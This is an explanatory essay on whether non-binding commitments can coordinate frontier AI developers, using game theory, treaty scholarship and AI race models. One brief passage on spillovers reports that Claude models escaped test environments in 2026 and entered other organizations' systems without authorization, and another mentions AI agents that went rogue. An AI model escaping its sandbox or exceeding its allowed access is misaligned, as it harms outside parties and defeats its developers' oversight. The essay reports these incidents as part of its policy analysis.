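# Can non-binding commitments coordinate AI developers whose policies affect one another?

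## What non-binding commitments are and how one developer's choices affect the others

A non-binding commitment is a public promise about conduct that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Governments have long made such promises to one another. Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence have made them too, mostly about how they will test their models, protect them from theft and report on them. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete closely, so one company's safety decisions affect what the others can do without falling too far behind. Soft coordination is the use of shared goals, reporting and peer pressure to align the policies of independent actors without binding rules. It is an open question whether this can work among companies that stand to gain so much by moving first.

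The main AI commitments so far are the White House Voluntary Commitments (July 2023), the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit (2024), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 29, 2026).

### Promises, contracts, regulations and standards

*Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the states of the Americas, defines an agreement as any mutual consent to a commitment about future behavior, and classifies agreements by what backs them. A contract is backed by law, usually the law of a particular country, so a party can sue if the other side doesn't do what it promised. What Hollis calls a political commitment is backed only by politics or morality. President Trump described the 2026 accord as this kind of commitment when he called it "morally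 binding", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

An agreement's wording can suggest whether it is legally binding. Hollis lists "shall" and "must" as signs of a treaty and "should", "seek" and "intend" as signs of a political commitment, though no particular word is decisive. Governments often want non-binding agreements. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments* that their main benefit is flexibility.

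Some AI promises are unilateral commitments rather than agreements in this sense. When a company publishes its own safety policy, nobody consents to anything in return. If the company later rewrites the policy, its rivals have less reason to complain than if it had made the promise to them.

A regulation differs from all of these because it applies whether or not the company agrees to it. Technical standards are easier to confuse with promises, since both are voluntary. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use, established by expert consensus and approved by a recognized body. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, compliance is mandatory for technical regulations but not for standards, though ISO notes that a standard can become mandatory when a law refers to it. A standard on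 its own is not a promise, so a developer can ignore a published testing standard without breaking its word. It makes a commitment only when it announces that it will follow the standard.

The definition includes "as such" because a promise without legal force can still have legal consequences. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement terms in the 2023 commitments, but said that a company that broke them might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission, the US consumer protection agency, has in the past treated broken public promises as unfair or deceptive practices. The offense would be misleading the public, however, so a company that words its promise loosely enough faces little risk.

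### Vague promises and measurable ones

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Concept of Legalization* that a commitment can be precise without being legally binding. They place international rules on three scales: obligation (how far the rule legally binds), precision (how clearly it specifies the conduct) and delegation (how much power third parties have to interpret and apply it). A rule can be high on one scale and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but on disarmament it only obliges its parties to pursue negotiations in good faith. Abbott and colleagues note that some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess whether a state has complied.

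An AI developer's commitment to "publish a report every six months" is easier to check than a commitment to "test thoroughly". Anyone can see whether a report came out on time, but two fair-minded people can look at the same testing record and disagree about whether the testing was thorough.

The 2023 White House text leans toward the first kind. The companies commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. They also promise to release model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model, "only when intended". As Ee and O'Brien observe in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the text doesn't indicate how the companies will decide this. To score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Some of these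 are easy to answer, such as whether the company offers bounties to outsiders who find flaws. Others are still vague, such as whether it "advances AI safety research". The paper recommends that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, and suggests a public report six months after signing.

A measurable commitment can still demand little. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing for them, while "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40 if they take it to mean ten below their usual speed. Likewise, a developer could keep a promise to report every six months by publishing thin reports on time. But a measurable promise makes a breach visible, which matters a lot when criticism is the only penalty.

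### Five ways developers affect one another

The reason to coordinate developers' safety policies is that they have spillovers. A spillover is an effect that one developer's or country's policy has on others and that the decision-maker does not bear.

Competitive pressure is the most familiar way one developer's choices affect the others. Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. About two weeks later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared a "code red" in an internal memo, moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying other projects, including advertising, according to press reports that Fortune (2025) summarized. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told reporters that the new model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). The episode is good evidence that one company's release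 changes another's priorities within weeks, but it is not evidence that OpenAI cut its testing short.

A dangerous model is also a hazard to people who had no say in building it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in 2026 in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. The owners of the systems Claude entered had no say in how carefully Anthropic isolated its tests. Tighter isolation would have required time and money from Anthropic, but much of the benefit would have gone to the owners.

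Releasing a model's weights can undo other developers' safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse a request or ban a user. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without those controls and retrain it to drop its refusals. Ee and O'Brien write that in 2023 Meta let users freely download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other White House signatories were more reluctant and some cited the danger of misuse. Someone whose request another company had blocked could then try Meta's model at home. Anthropic has more recently warned about the cyber risks of open-weight releases, especially Chinese ones, as NDTV reported in *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. The harm to other developers' safeguards depends on how capable the released model is compared with theirs, and is rather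 small if it is far behind.

A careful AI company also has reason to worry that a careless one will damage its reputation, because the public and politicians do not always distinguish between AI companies. By September 2026, many leading executives had called for slower development after several incidents in which AI agents went rogue, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In a later version of that story, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe the White House meeting that produced the accord as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. Six companies signed, though the incidents that Infosecurity Magazine lists came from three of them. The incidents were not the only reason for the meeting, since local opposition to data centers was also on the agenda.

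The last spillover is a benefit. When one developer learns how users get around a model's safeguards and tells the others, all of them can block the method. The 2023 signatories promised to share such findings, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for exchanging safety practices. Such research is likely to be undersupplied for the same reason that caution is. The company that pays for it gets only part of the return, and rivals can use the results for free.

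### Two situations that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finished model and must choose between delaying it for further testing and releasing it now. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The first table shows a social dilemma, in which each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

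| Social dilemma | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by releasing whatever B does. If B delays, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. B reasons the same way, so both release and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had delayed.

In an assurance problem, each actor wants to cooperate if the others do, but holds back because it doesn't trust them to. Delaying together is now worth 5 to each developer and releasing alone is worth 3, while the other payoffs are unchanged.

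| Assurance problem | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A's best choice does depend on B's, since A prefers to delay if B delays and to release if B releases. Two outcomes are stable, both delaying and both releasing, and the developers can get stuck in the worse one just because each expects the other to release.

If A and B promise each other to delay in the social dilemma, the promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. Trust doesn't help either, because the surer A is that B will keep its word, the surer A is of getting 5 by breaking its own. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. The promise will hold only if breaking it carries a penalty, which must exceed 2 with these payoffs. The penalty could be lost customers, public criticism or how B behaves the next time.

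In the assurance problem, no penalty is necessary. The promise only has to change each developer's expectations of the other a little, because A does better by delaying whenever it thinks the chance that B will delay is above one in three. However, A wants B to delay even if A secretly plans to release, because A then gets 3 instead of 1. B therefore has some reason to discount A's promise, since A gave up nothing to make it.

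Which table better describes real developers depends on how much a company gains by being first and how much of the damage from a bad release falls on the company itself. There are signs of both. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly on its alignment tests. The blogger thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic's lead now allowed it to hold back its own larger models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. A player in an assurance problem would reason this way. But the Greek news site Reporter.gr, drawing on Reuters in *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, described deep distrust between the heads of the two companies and asked whether any competitor could financially bear to slow down first. Distrust alone would fit the second table, but the first fits better if slowing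 down would be too costly even when a rival also slowed.

Both tables also leave out most AI developers. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026 alone, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei that NDTV cites. A promise between two American firms would not have covered any of those companies.

### Compliance and effect

A developer complies with a commitment when it does what it promised. The commitment's effect is the difference between what the developer does and what it would have done without the commitment. Suppose one developer promises 30 days of testing before each release and delivers them, but had planned 30 days anyway. It complied, but the promise had no effect. A second developer promises 90 days and delivers 60, when it would otherwise have done 30. It broke its promise, but the promise doubled its testing. Counting only kept promises would rank the first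 developer's commitment above the second's, even though only the second increased testing.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made this point about treaties. They accepted other scholars' finding that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, but doubted the conclusion that breaches are therefore best handled through consultation, technical help and transparency. They compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn. States likewise tend to sign agreements they can keep.

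A commitment's depth is how far an actor must depart from what it would have done anyway in order to comply. Deeper commitments are more tempting to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A perfect compliance record may therefore mean either that commitments work without enforcement or only that they required little change.

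Compliance with a measurable promise is easier to observe than the promise's effect, which requires an estimate of what the developer would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues want companies to report on each commitment partly for this reason, but a company's own account of what it would have done is weak evidence. Researchers could instead compare signatories with companies that did not sign, but spillovers distort that comparison. If a signatory's delay encourages an outsider to delay as well, the gap between them shrinks and the promise looks less effective than it was. If the outsider speeds up in response, the gap widens and the promise looks like a success, even though developers as a group may be little more cautious than before.

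## What game theory says about promises nobody enforces

In the social dilemma between developers A and B, a promise to delay changes nothing unless breaking it carries a penalty. In the assurance problem, the promise only has to convince each developer that the other has a better than one-in-three chance of delaying. Game theorists disagree about whether a promise that anyone could make and break without penalty can convince them of that.

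### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be verified by the listener. Farrell and Rabin explain in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such messages can still matter because the listener may act on them. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about the speaker's own plans. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if a speaker who did not plan to carry it out would not want the listener to believe it.

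Suppose A tells B that it will delay. In the social dilemma, this statement is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. In the assurance problem, it is self-committing, because if B believes A and delays, A does better by delaying too. But it is still not self-signaling, because A wants B to delay even if A plans to release.

The game theorist Robert Aumann based an objection on this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his game, two players get 9 each if both take a risky cooperative option and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 8. Each player therefore wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, 1998). However, cooperating requires more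 confidence in the other player in his game than in the developers' game. A player in his game should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is at least seven in eight.

One reply is that few players would have a reason to lie. If A expects B to believe its promise, A does better by keeping it. Lying makes sense only if A plans to release because it doubts B will believe its promise, but promises to delay anyway in case B does. Charness reports that Farrell argued in 1988 that the objection is compelling if a player chooses its move before its message, but much less clear if the message comes first. A developer that has already fixed its launch date reveals little by promising caution, while one that is still undecided may change its plans because it expects its rival to respond. Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would help a good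 deal anyway, and Charness's experiments with students mostly supported this when the message came first.

These replies assume that the players know each other's payoffs. In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (2002), Baliga and Morris drop that assumption. In their example, two firms each receive 100 if both invest, and investing costs 90. But with probability 1/5, firm 1's cost is 110, and it will not invest whatever firm 2 does. Because of that risk, firm 2 will not invest either, since its expected gain from investing is at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10.

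Now suppose firm 1 announces its cost. If firm 2's investment would hurt firm 1 slightly, a high-cost firm 1 has no reason to encourage firm 2 to invest, so it tells the truth, and both firms invest whenever firm 1's cost is low. If firm 2's investment would help firm 1 slightly, a high-cost firm 1 claims its cost is low. Firm 2 then learns nothing from the announcement, and neither firm invests.

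AI developers resemble the second case, since a developer determined to release gains when its rival delays. It will therefore make the same promise as a developer that would delay if its rival did. B can tell the two apart only if the promise comes with a sacrifice. In the assurance table, B's trust raises the payoff from 1 to 3 for a developer determined to release, and from 1 to 5 for one that would delay. A step that lowers a developer's payoff by between 2 and 4, such as opening its testing to outside inspectors, would therefore make sense only for the second developer. Signing a statement usually lowers the payoff by much less than that.

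Talk also works less well when the speakers want different agreements. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models firms considering entry into a market with room for only one. Talking helped the firms coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. Farrell suggests that the choice of compatibility standards has the same structure. AI developers might likewise all want a common testing standard, but each might want its own to be chosen.

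### When the game repeats

Developers release models repeatedly, so they can punish a broken promise without a court by ceasing to cooperate. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), Aumann described repetition as an enforcement mechanism. The central result, the folk theorem, is roughly that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

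How much the developers must care about the future depends on the payoffs. In the social dilemma, a developer gets T = 5 if it releases while the other delays, R = 3 if both delay, and P = 1 if both release. The discount factor d is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Suppose each developer delays until it notices that the other has cheated, and always releases after that. A cheater then gets T for k periods before the other notices, and P in every later period.

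Keeping the promise is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P·d^k/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

Payoffs at the time of discovery must count for at least half as much as payoffs today. If the rival notices after one period, d must be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to about 0.84 if noticing takes four periods and about 0.92 if it takes eight.

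Rivals notice a launch on the day it happens, but they may take months to find out that a developer cut its testing short, if they ever do. Repeated interaction therefore supports promises about release dates better than promises about the quality of tests. In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of models of climate agreements, Harstad (2024) similarly argues that getting countries to comply can be harder than getting them to join, because a country that breaks its word can expect the others to keep theirs until they observe the breach.

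The discount factor also has to account for the chance that the game will end. If d is 0.95 but there is a 20 percent chance each period that the rivalry stops for some outside reason, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. That is enough to sustain cooperation if rivals notice cheating within two periods, but not if they need four.

Promises are still useful when the game is repeated. The next table compares two plans over the whole repeated game, assuming that d = 0.9 and that cheating is noticed after one period.

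| Repeated social dilemma | B delays until A cheats | B always releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays until B cheats | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| A always releases | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is an assurance problem, because repeated interaction gives the developers two stable outcomes and a promise can help them settle on the better one. Doing so takes very little trust. A does better with the conditional plan if it believes there is more than a one-in-17 chance that B has adopted it too. If cheating takes four periods to notice, the threshold rises to more than one in three.

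Aumann's objection applies here too, because an A that will always release still prefers that B try the conditional plan, which gives A 14 instead of 10. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms that propose to restrict their output in this way, and note that the proposal would become self-signaling if the punishment left a cheater sufficiently worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. In the table, the others would have to hold the cheater to less than about 0.56 per period, but going back to racing leaves it with 1.

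A threat also has to be credible. In Aumann's lecture, one player can punish the other only by hurting itself, so the proof needs a further punishment for anyone who fails to punish. Developers can make credible threats more easily, because the best response to a rival that releases is to release too. But after a breach, both developers would gain from forgiving each other and starting again, and a developer that expects forgiveness has little to fear from breaking its promise.

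### A prize that ends the race

The folk theorem assumes that the players face the same game every time. Many accounts of AI competition suppose instead that the first company to build a sufficiently capable system would gain a permanent lead, and some mathematical models of AI races make the same assumption.

A larger one-time temptation makes restraint harder but not impossible. If T rises from 5 to 21, the ratio in the condition rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The discount factor must then be at least 0.90 if rivals notice cheating after one period and 0.97 if they need four. In an example from Aumann with similar proportions, a player can take 100 once instead of 10 every period, and cooperation fails once the discount rate exceeds about 10 percent. He says players who can wait are more likely to get peace.

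A permanent prize is different. Suppose that a developer that releases alone for one period gets its 5 and also a chance q of winning the race, which pays v in every later period. If it doesn't win, its rival punishes it as before. Cheating is then worth 5 + d[qv + (1 − q)]/(1 − d), while restraint is still worth 3/(1 − d). As long as q(v − 1) is below 2, restraint is at least as good when

d ≥ 2/(4 − q(v − 1)).

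When v = 21, the requirement is still 0.50 if there is no chance of winning. A 5 percent chance raises it to 0.67, and a 10 percent chance raises it to 1, so no developer that discounts the future at all will hold back. Patience no longer helps, because a more patient developer also values the prize more.

A known end date is just as damaging. If both developers know that the next round is the last, both will cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since they will cheat in the last round whatever happens, the threat of doing so can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

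These results depend on what the developers believe about q, whether or not the prize exists. Leads so far have often been short. OpenAI, for example, answered Google's Gemini 3 within about a month. But two companies could both recognize this and still abandon an agreement because each thinks the next model might be decisive.

### Small agreements and shallow ones

With more than two developers, each must also decide whether to join an agreement. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such agreements could achieve little.

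In a simple model with ten developers, each unit of caution by any developer adds 1 to every developer's payoff, including its own, and taking q units subtracts q²/2 from the payoff of the developer that takes them. Without an agreement, each developer takes one unit and gets a payoff of 9.5. If all ten did what was best for the group, each would take ten units and get 50.

Now suppose the members of an agreement do what is best for them jointly, so each of m members takes m units. Three members would take three units each and get 11.5, while the seven outsiders would get 15.5 for doing much less. A fourth would get only 14 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three members because a member that leaves a larger one saves a lot of effort, while those that remain cut theirs only slightly. Harstad gives three as the usual maximum in models with this kind of cost and benefit.

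The agreement can grow if it requires less of its members. If it requires each member to do only 35 percent of what would be best for the members jointly, all ten developers stay in, each takes 3.5 units, and each gets about 28.9. That is well below 50, but far better than anyone gets under the demanding agreement among three. Harstad summarizes results of this kind as "modesty may pay".

The limit of three depends on the functions in the model. Barrett (1999) found that three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while about 200 can sustain it on others, but only when the gains from cooperating are small. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reached a similar conclusion in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, and cited the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. Karp and Simon (2012) object that the consensus on small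 coalitions rests on particular examples. Using a more general model, they identify conditions under which a coalition can be large even when the gains from cooperating are too.

The number of parties is less of an obstacle to agreement on frontier AI than on the climate, since only a few companies are at the frontier. An agreement could in principle include all of them and still demand a lot from each. It would become harder to sustain as more companies caught up, including the Chinese developers that an American agreement leaves out.

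The ten developers could do better in a repeated game if any breach ended the agreement for good. If every developer takes q units of caution, one that cheats by going back to a single unit gains (q − 1)²/2 until the others notice, then loses the benefits of cooperation. Restraint then requires d^k ≥ (q − 1)/18. Doubling caution to two units requires a d^k of only 0.06, while full cooperation requires 0.5. But to punish one cheat, the nine honest developers would have to give up all their own gains, so they would be tempted to keep cooperating without it. Barrett's second model allows only threats that the members would not want to renegotiate afterwards, which rules out many of the harshest punishments.

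In this example, the temptation to cheat grows with the square of the extra caution, while the loss from a collapse grows only in proportion to it. The same pattern limits the depth of treaties in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, which is why they expect parties without strong enforcement to choose shallow agreements.

The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticized, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, blame most breaches on ambiguous treaties, limited capacity and changed circumstances, and they consider retaliation costly and often misdirected. Their objection to retaliation applies to AI, because a developer that answers a breach by dropping its own safeguards also harms the developers that kept their word. These scholars also argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, by reducing the cheater's expected gain. In the repeated game, this amounts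 to lowering k. Both sides can therefore agree on the value of reporting and inspection, but they disagree about how much an agreement can require if it relies on these alone.

### The case for softer promises

Adding penalties could make agreements shallower if governments or companies signed only what they were sure to fulfill, which is one of the main arguments for leaving agreements non-binding. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, accept that binding law makes commitments more credible. But they argue that softer arrangements are easier to negotiate, let governments keep more of their independence and allow them to learn when they are unsure what an agreement will involve. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats legal force, depth and monitoring as separate choices that states trade off against one another.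 A state that insists on a binding text may have to accept weaker obligations or monitoring. Victor applied similar reasoning to climate policy in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). Governments often don't know what they will be able to deliver, so careful ones promise less when the promise is binding.

In the social dilemma, for example, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter deliberate cheating. But suppose A sees a 30 percent chance of breaking the promise by accident, perhaps because a security upgrade takes longer than planned. Mutual delay is worth only 2 more to A than mutual release, so if the penalty is above about 6.7, the expected penalty exceeds that gain, and A will refuse to sign or will ask for an easier promise. A penalty between 2 and 6.7 would avoid both problems.

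If the payoff from cheating is 21 instead of 5, the penalty must exceed 18 to deter it, and no developer with that risk of accidental failure would accept such a penalty. So the argument for soft agreements is strongest when accidental failure is likely and the temptation to cheat is modest, and weak when one breach could decide the race. Excusing failures that a developer reports promptly could reduce the conflict between deterring cheating and keeping the penalty acceptable, but someone would then have to judge which failures were accidental.

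A developer can also make its own promise more credible by making it easier to keep. In Harstad's model, countries that invest heavily in renewable energy have less to gain from breaking an emissions promise. An AI company that builds faster testing tools would lose less time by testing properly, so it would have less to gain from breaking a promise to test.

### Spillovers that need no agreement

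Not every spillover justifies coordination. In *Currency wars or efficient spillovers?* (2017), the economist Anton Korinek sets out three conditions under which countries cannot all gain by coordinating their policies: no government uses its size to move world prices in its favor, each government has the tools to control its country's dealings with the rest of the world, and international markets are complete and work freely, so that whatever one country does to another has a price.

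Under these conditions, spillovers only shift wealth between countries, and no agreement could make one country better off without making another worse off. Korinek's example is a group of emerging economies that tax incoming capital. Each new tax diverts capital to the other countries, which respond by raising their own taxes. The result is efficient under the three conditions, even though it looks like an arms race.

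Much of the competitive pressure between AI companies is of this kind. When Google's new model draws customers away from OpenAI, OpenAI loses revenue, but Google and the customers gain. If the companies agreed to spare each other such losses, they would mainly be protecting themselves. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices. Talks that help developers delay a dangerous model could also help them delay a useful one.

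The hazards do not meet the third condition. The organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had no market in which to charge Anthropic for the risk beforehand. Korinek lists the development of a general AI that endangers humanity as a classic global externality, alongside greenhouse gases and nuclear proliferation. In his pollution example, each country counts only its own share of the damage, so a country with a tenth of the world's population ignores nine tenths of the harm its pollution does through the global environment.

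Published model weights also violate the second condition, because a government has few ways to keep copies out of its country. Korinek suggests that countries with better tools should help those with worse ones, for instance by limiting capital outflows to countries that cannot control inflows. For AI, a developer's home country can act before the weights are public, while the countries where people misuse them can only act afterwards.

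The first condition also fails, because a few companies and countries have great market power in AI. The remedy for that is more competition, not the joint restraint that unpriced hazards may require. Korinek's theorem is about governments, and he treats its conditions as a benchmark that the real world never fully meets. It still gives a reason to aim agreements at specific hazards, such as theft of model weights or inadequate isolation of tests. A general promise to release models more slowly would reduce some hazards but also restrain harmless competition.

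### Promises made to keep regulators away

Companies may restrain themselves even when they don't trust their rivals, if doing so prevents a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to bear the cost of campaigning for regulation. If it campaigns, the companies and the public both try to influence the rule the government adopts.

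Suppose a rule would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. The public would net 6 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign with voluntary measures worth slightly more than 6. The public is then a little better off than if it had campaigned, and the companies avoid both the stricter rule and the cost of fighting it. If a scandal lowers the cost of campaigning to 1, the companies must offer more than 9. If campaigning costs nothing, they must offer measures worth as much as the rule, and they gain nothing from acting first.

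The threat of regulation thus gives developers some of the incentive that penalties provide in other models, and voluntary measures should weaken when the threat recedes. But developers can still free ride. A law would usually apply to the whole industry, so each developer benefits when the others do enough to prevent it and would prefer to leave the effort to them.

In the model, the public also sees what the companies have done before it decides whether to campaign. AI companies often offer promises about future conduct instead. If the public treats a promise as worth 6 and stands down, the companies can deliver 2 and still avoid the law, at least until the public notices and decides a second campaign is worthwhile.

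## Mathematical models of competing AI developers

The games above apply to many kinds of rivalry, but since 2013 economists, philosophers and computer scientists have also built models specifically for AI. In nearly all of these models, safety work takes time or money, so a developer that skips it gets ahead but makes a disaster more likely. Their conclusions about whether promises can help differ, mainly because the models use different assumptions about what developers know, whether developers can respond to one another and what the winner gets.

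### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

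A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway, and the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity increase the danger, while a higher µ reduces it because capability then matters more than cutting safety.

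Knowing more about capabilities makes things worse. The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little other hope of winning. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts safety if a rival is close behind. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Disaster can still be less likely when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent in the first case and 78 percent in the second. It is 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

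This result counts against commitments to more transparency, but it rests on narrow assumptions. The teams learn about each other's capabilities but not their precautions. They choose their safety level only once, so none of them can respond to what a rival does. The first team to finish takes everything, which is why a narrow lead is so dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by merging, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also mention agreements to take more precautions than teams otherwise would in a race, but they don't model what would make teams keep such an agreement.

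Enmity is only one of the things that affect the incentive to cooperate. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) name five conditions that favor cooperation:

- high trust: each developer expects the others to cooperate
- shared upside: all gain a lot if all cooperate
- low exposure: a developer loses little if it cooperates alone
- low advantage: a developer gains little if it defects alone
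- shared downside: all lose a lot if all defect

A public promise works mostly through trust. OpenAI's summary of the paper lists public commitments to a high safety standard as one way to build trust, along with openness about safety spending and joint work on benchmarks. Trust alone doesn't solve the social dilemma between developers A and B, but it could help if the advantage of releasing alone were smaller. If the payoff from releasing alone were 2 instead of 5, the game would become an assurance problem, and each developer would do better by delaying if it thought the other was more likely than not to delay.

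Lower exposure makes it easier to justify delaying in the original assurance problem. If the payoff from delaying alone were 0.5 instead of 0, a developer would do better to delay whenever the chance that its rival will delay is above one in five, rather than one in three. A customer that agreed to wait for a properly tested model would lower the developer's exposure.

### Norms that spread by imitation

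Developers may also copy what seems to work for others instead of calculating their best move. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models this using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. The players are 100 members of the AI community, divided into groups such as laboratories or university departments. Each member either follows an ethical norm, which means giving up a fraction c of what it has, or ignores the norm.

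If enough members of a group follow the norm, nobody in the group suffers a loss. If too few do, every member loses a fraction m of what it has with probability r. Within the same group, members who ignore the norm are always better off by c than those who follow it. A member therefore benefits from following the norm only if its decision might bring the group up to the required number.

A member is more likely to be decisive in a small group. If half the population follows the norm and each group needs half its members to follow it, a member of a group of four has a 37.5 percent chance of being decisive, compared with about 18 percent in a group of 20. When r × m is 0.5, following the norm is worth a cost of up to about 19 percent in the small group and about 9 percent in the large one.

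LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that cooperation is more likely when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small and when people believe failure would be serious. They recommend voluntary participation and warn against combining many demands in one document, because a member that would accept most of them may still reject the whole document. They suggest that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which its 193 member states were to vote on, set out a common framework whose details each state could fill in.

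These recommendations are about getting people to sign up. The model can't show whether they will keep their word, because it assumes that everyone who says they will cooperate does so. The advice to work in small groups also assumes that one group's failure doesn't harm the others. A norm of documenting data can succeed in one university department whatever other departments do. But when one frontier developer's release endangers everyone, the group has to include the whole industry.

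### Pledges that carry a sanction

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a race creates a social dilemma. Two developers work through a series of steps toward a large prize. At each step, a developer can follow safety procedures, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed s. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of losing everything. Here too, developers tend to imitate those who do well.

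In a short race, the prize matters much more than income along the way. Two unsafe developers earn s times as much per step as two safe ones, but lose it with probability p. Two developers are better off both being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation leads them to be safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer can also take the whole prize from a safe one.

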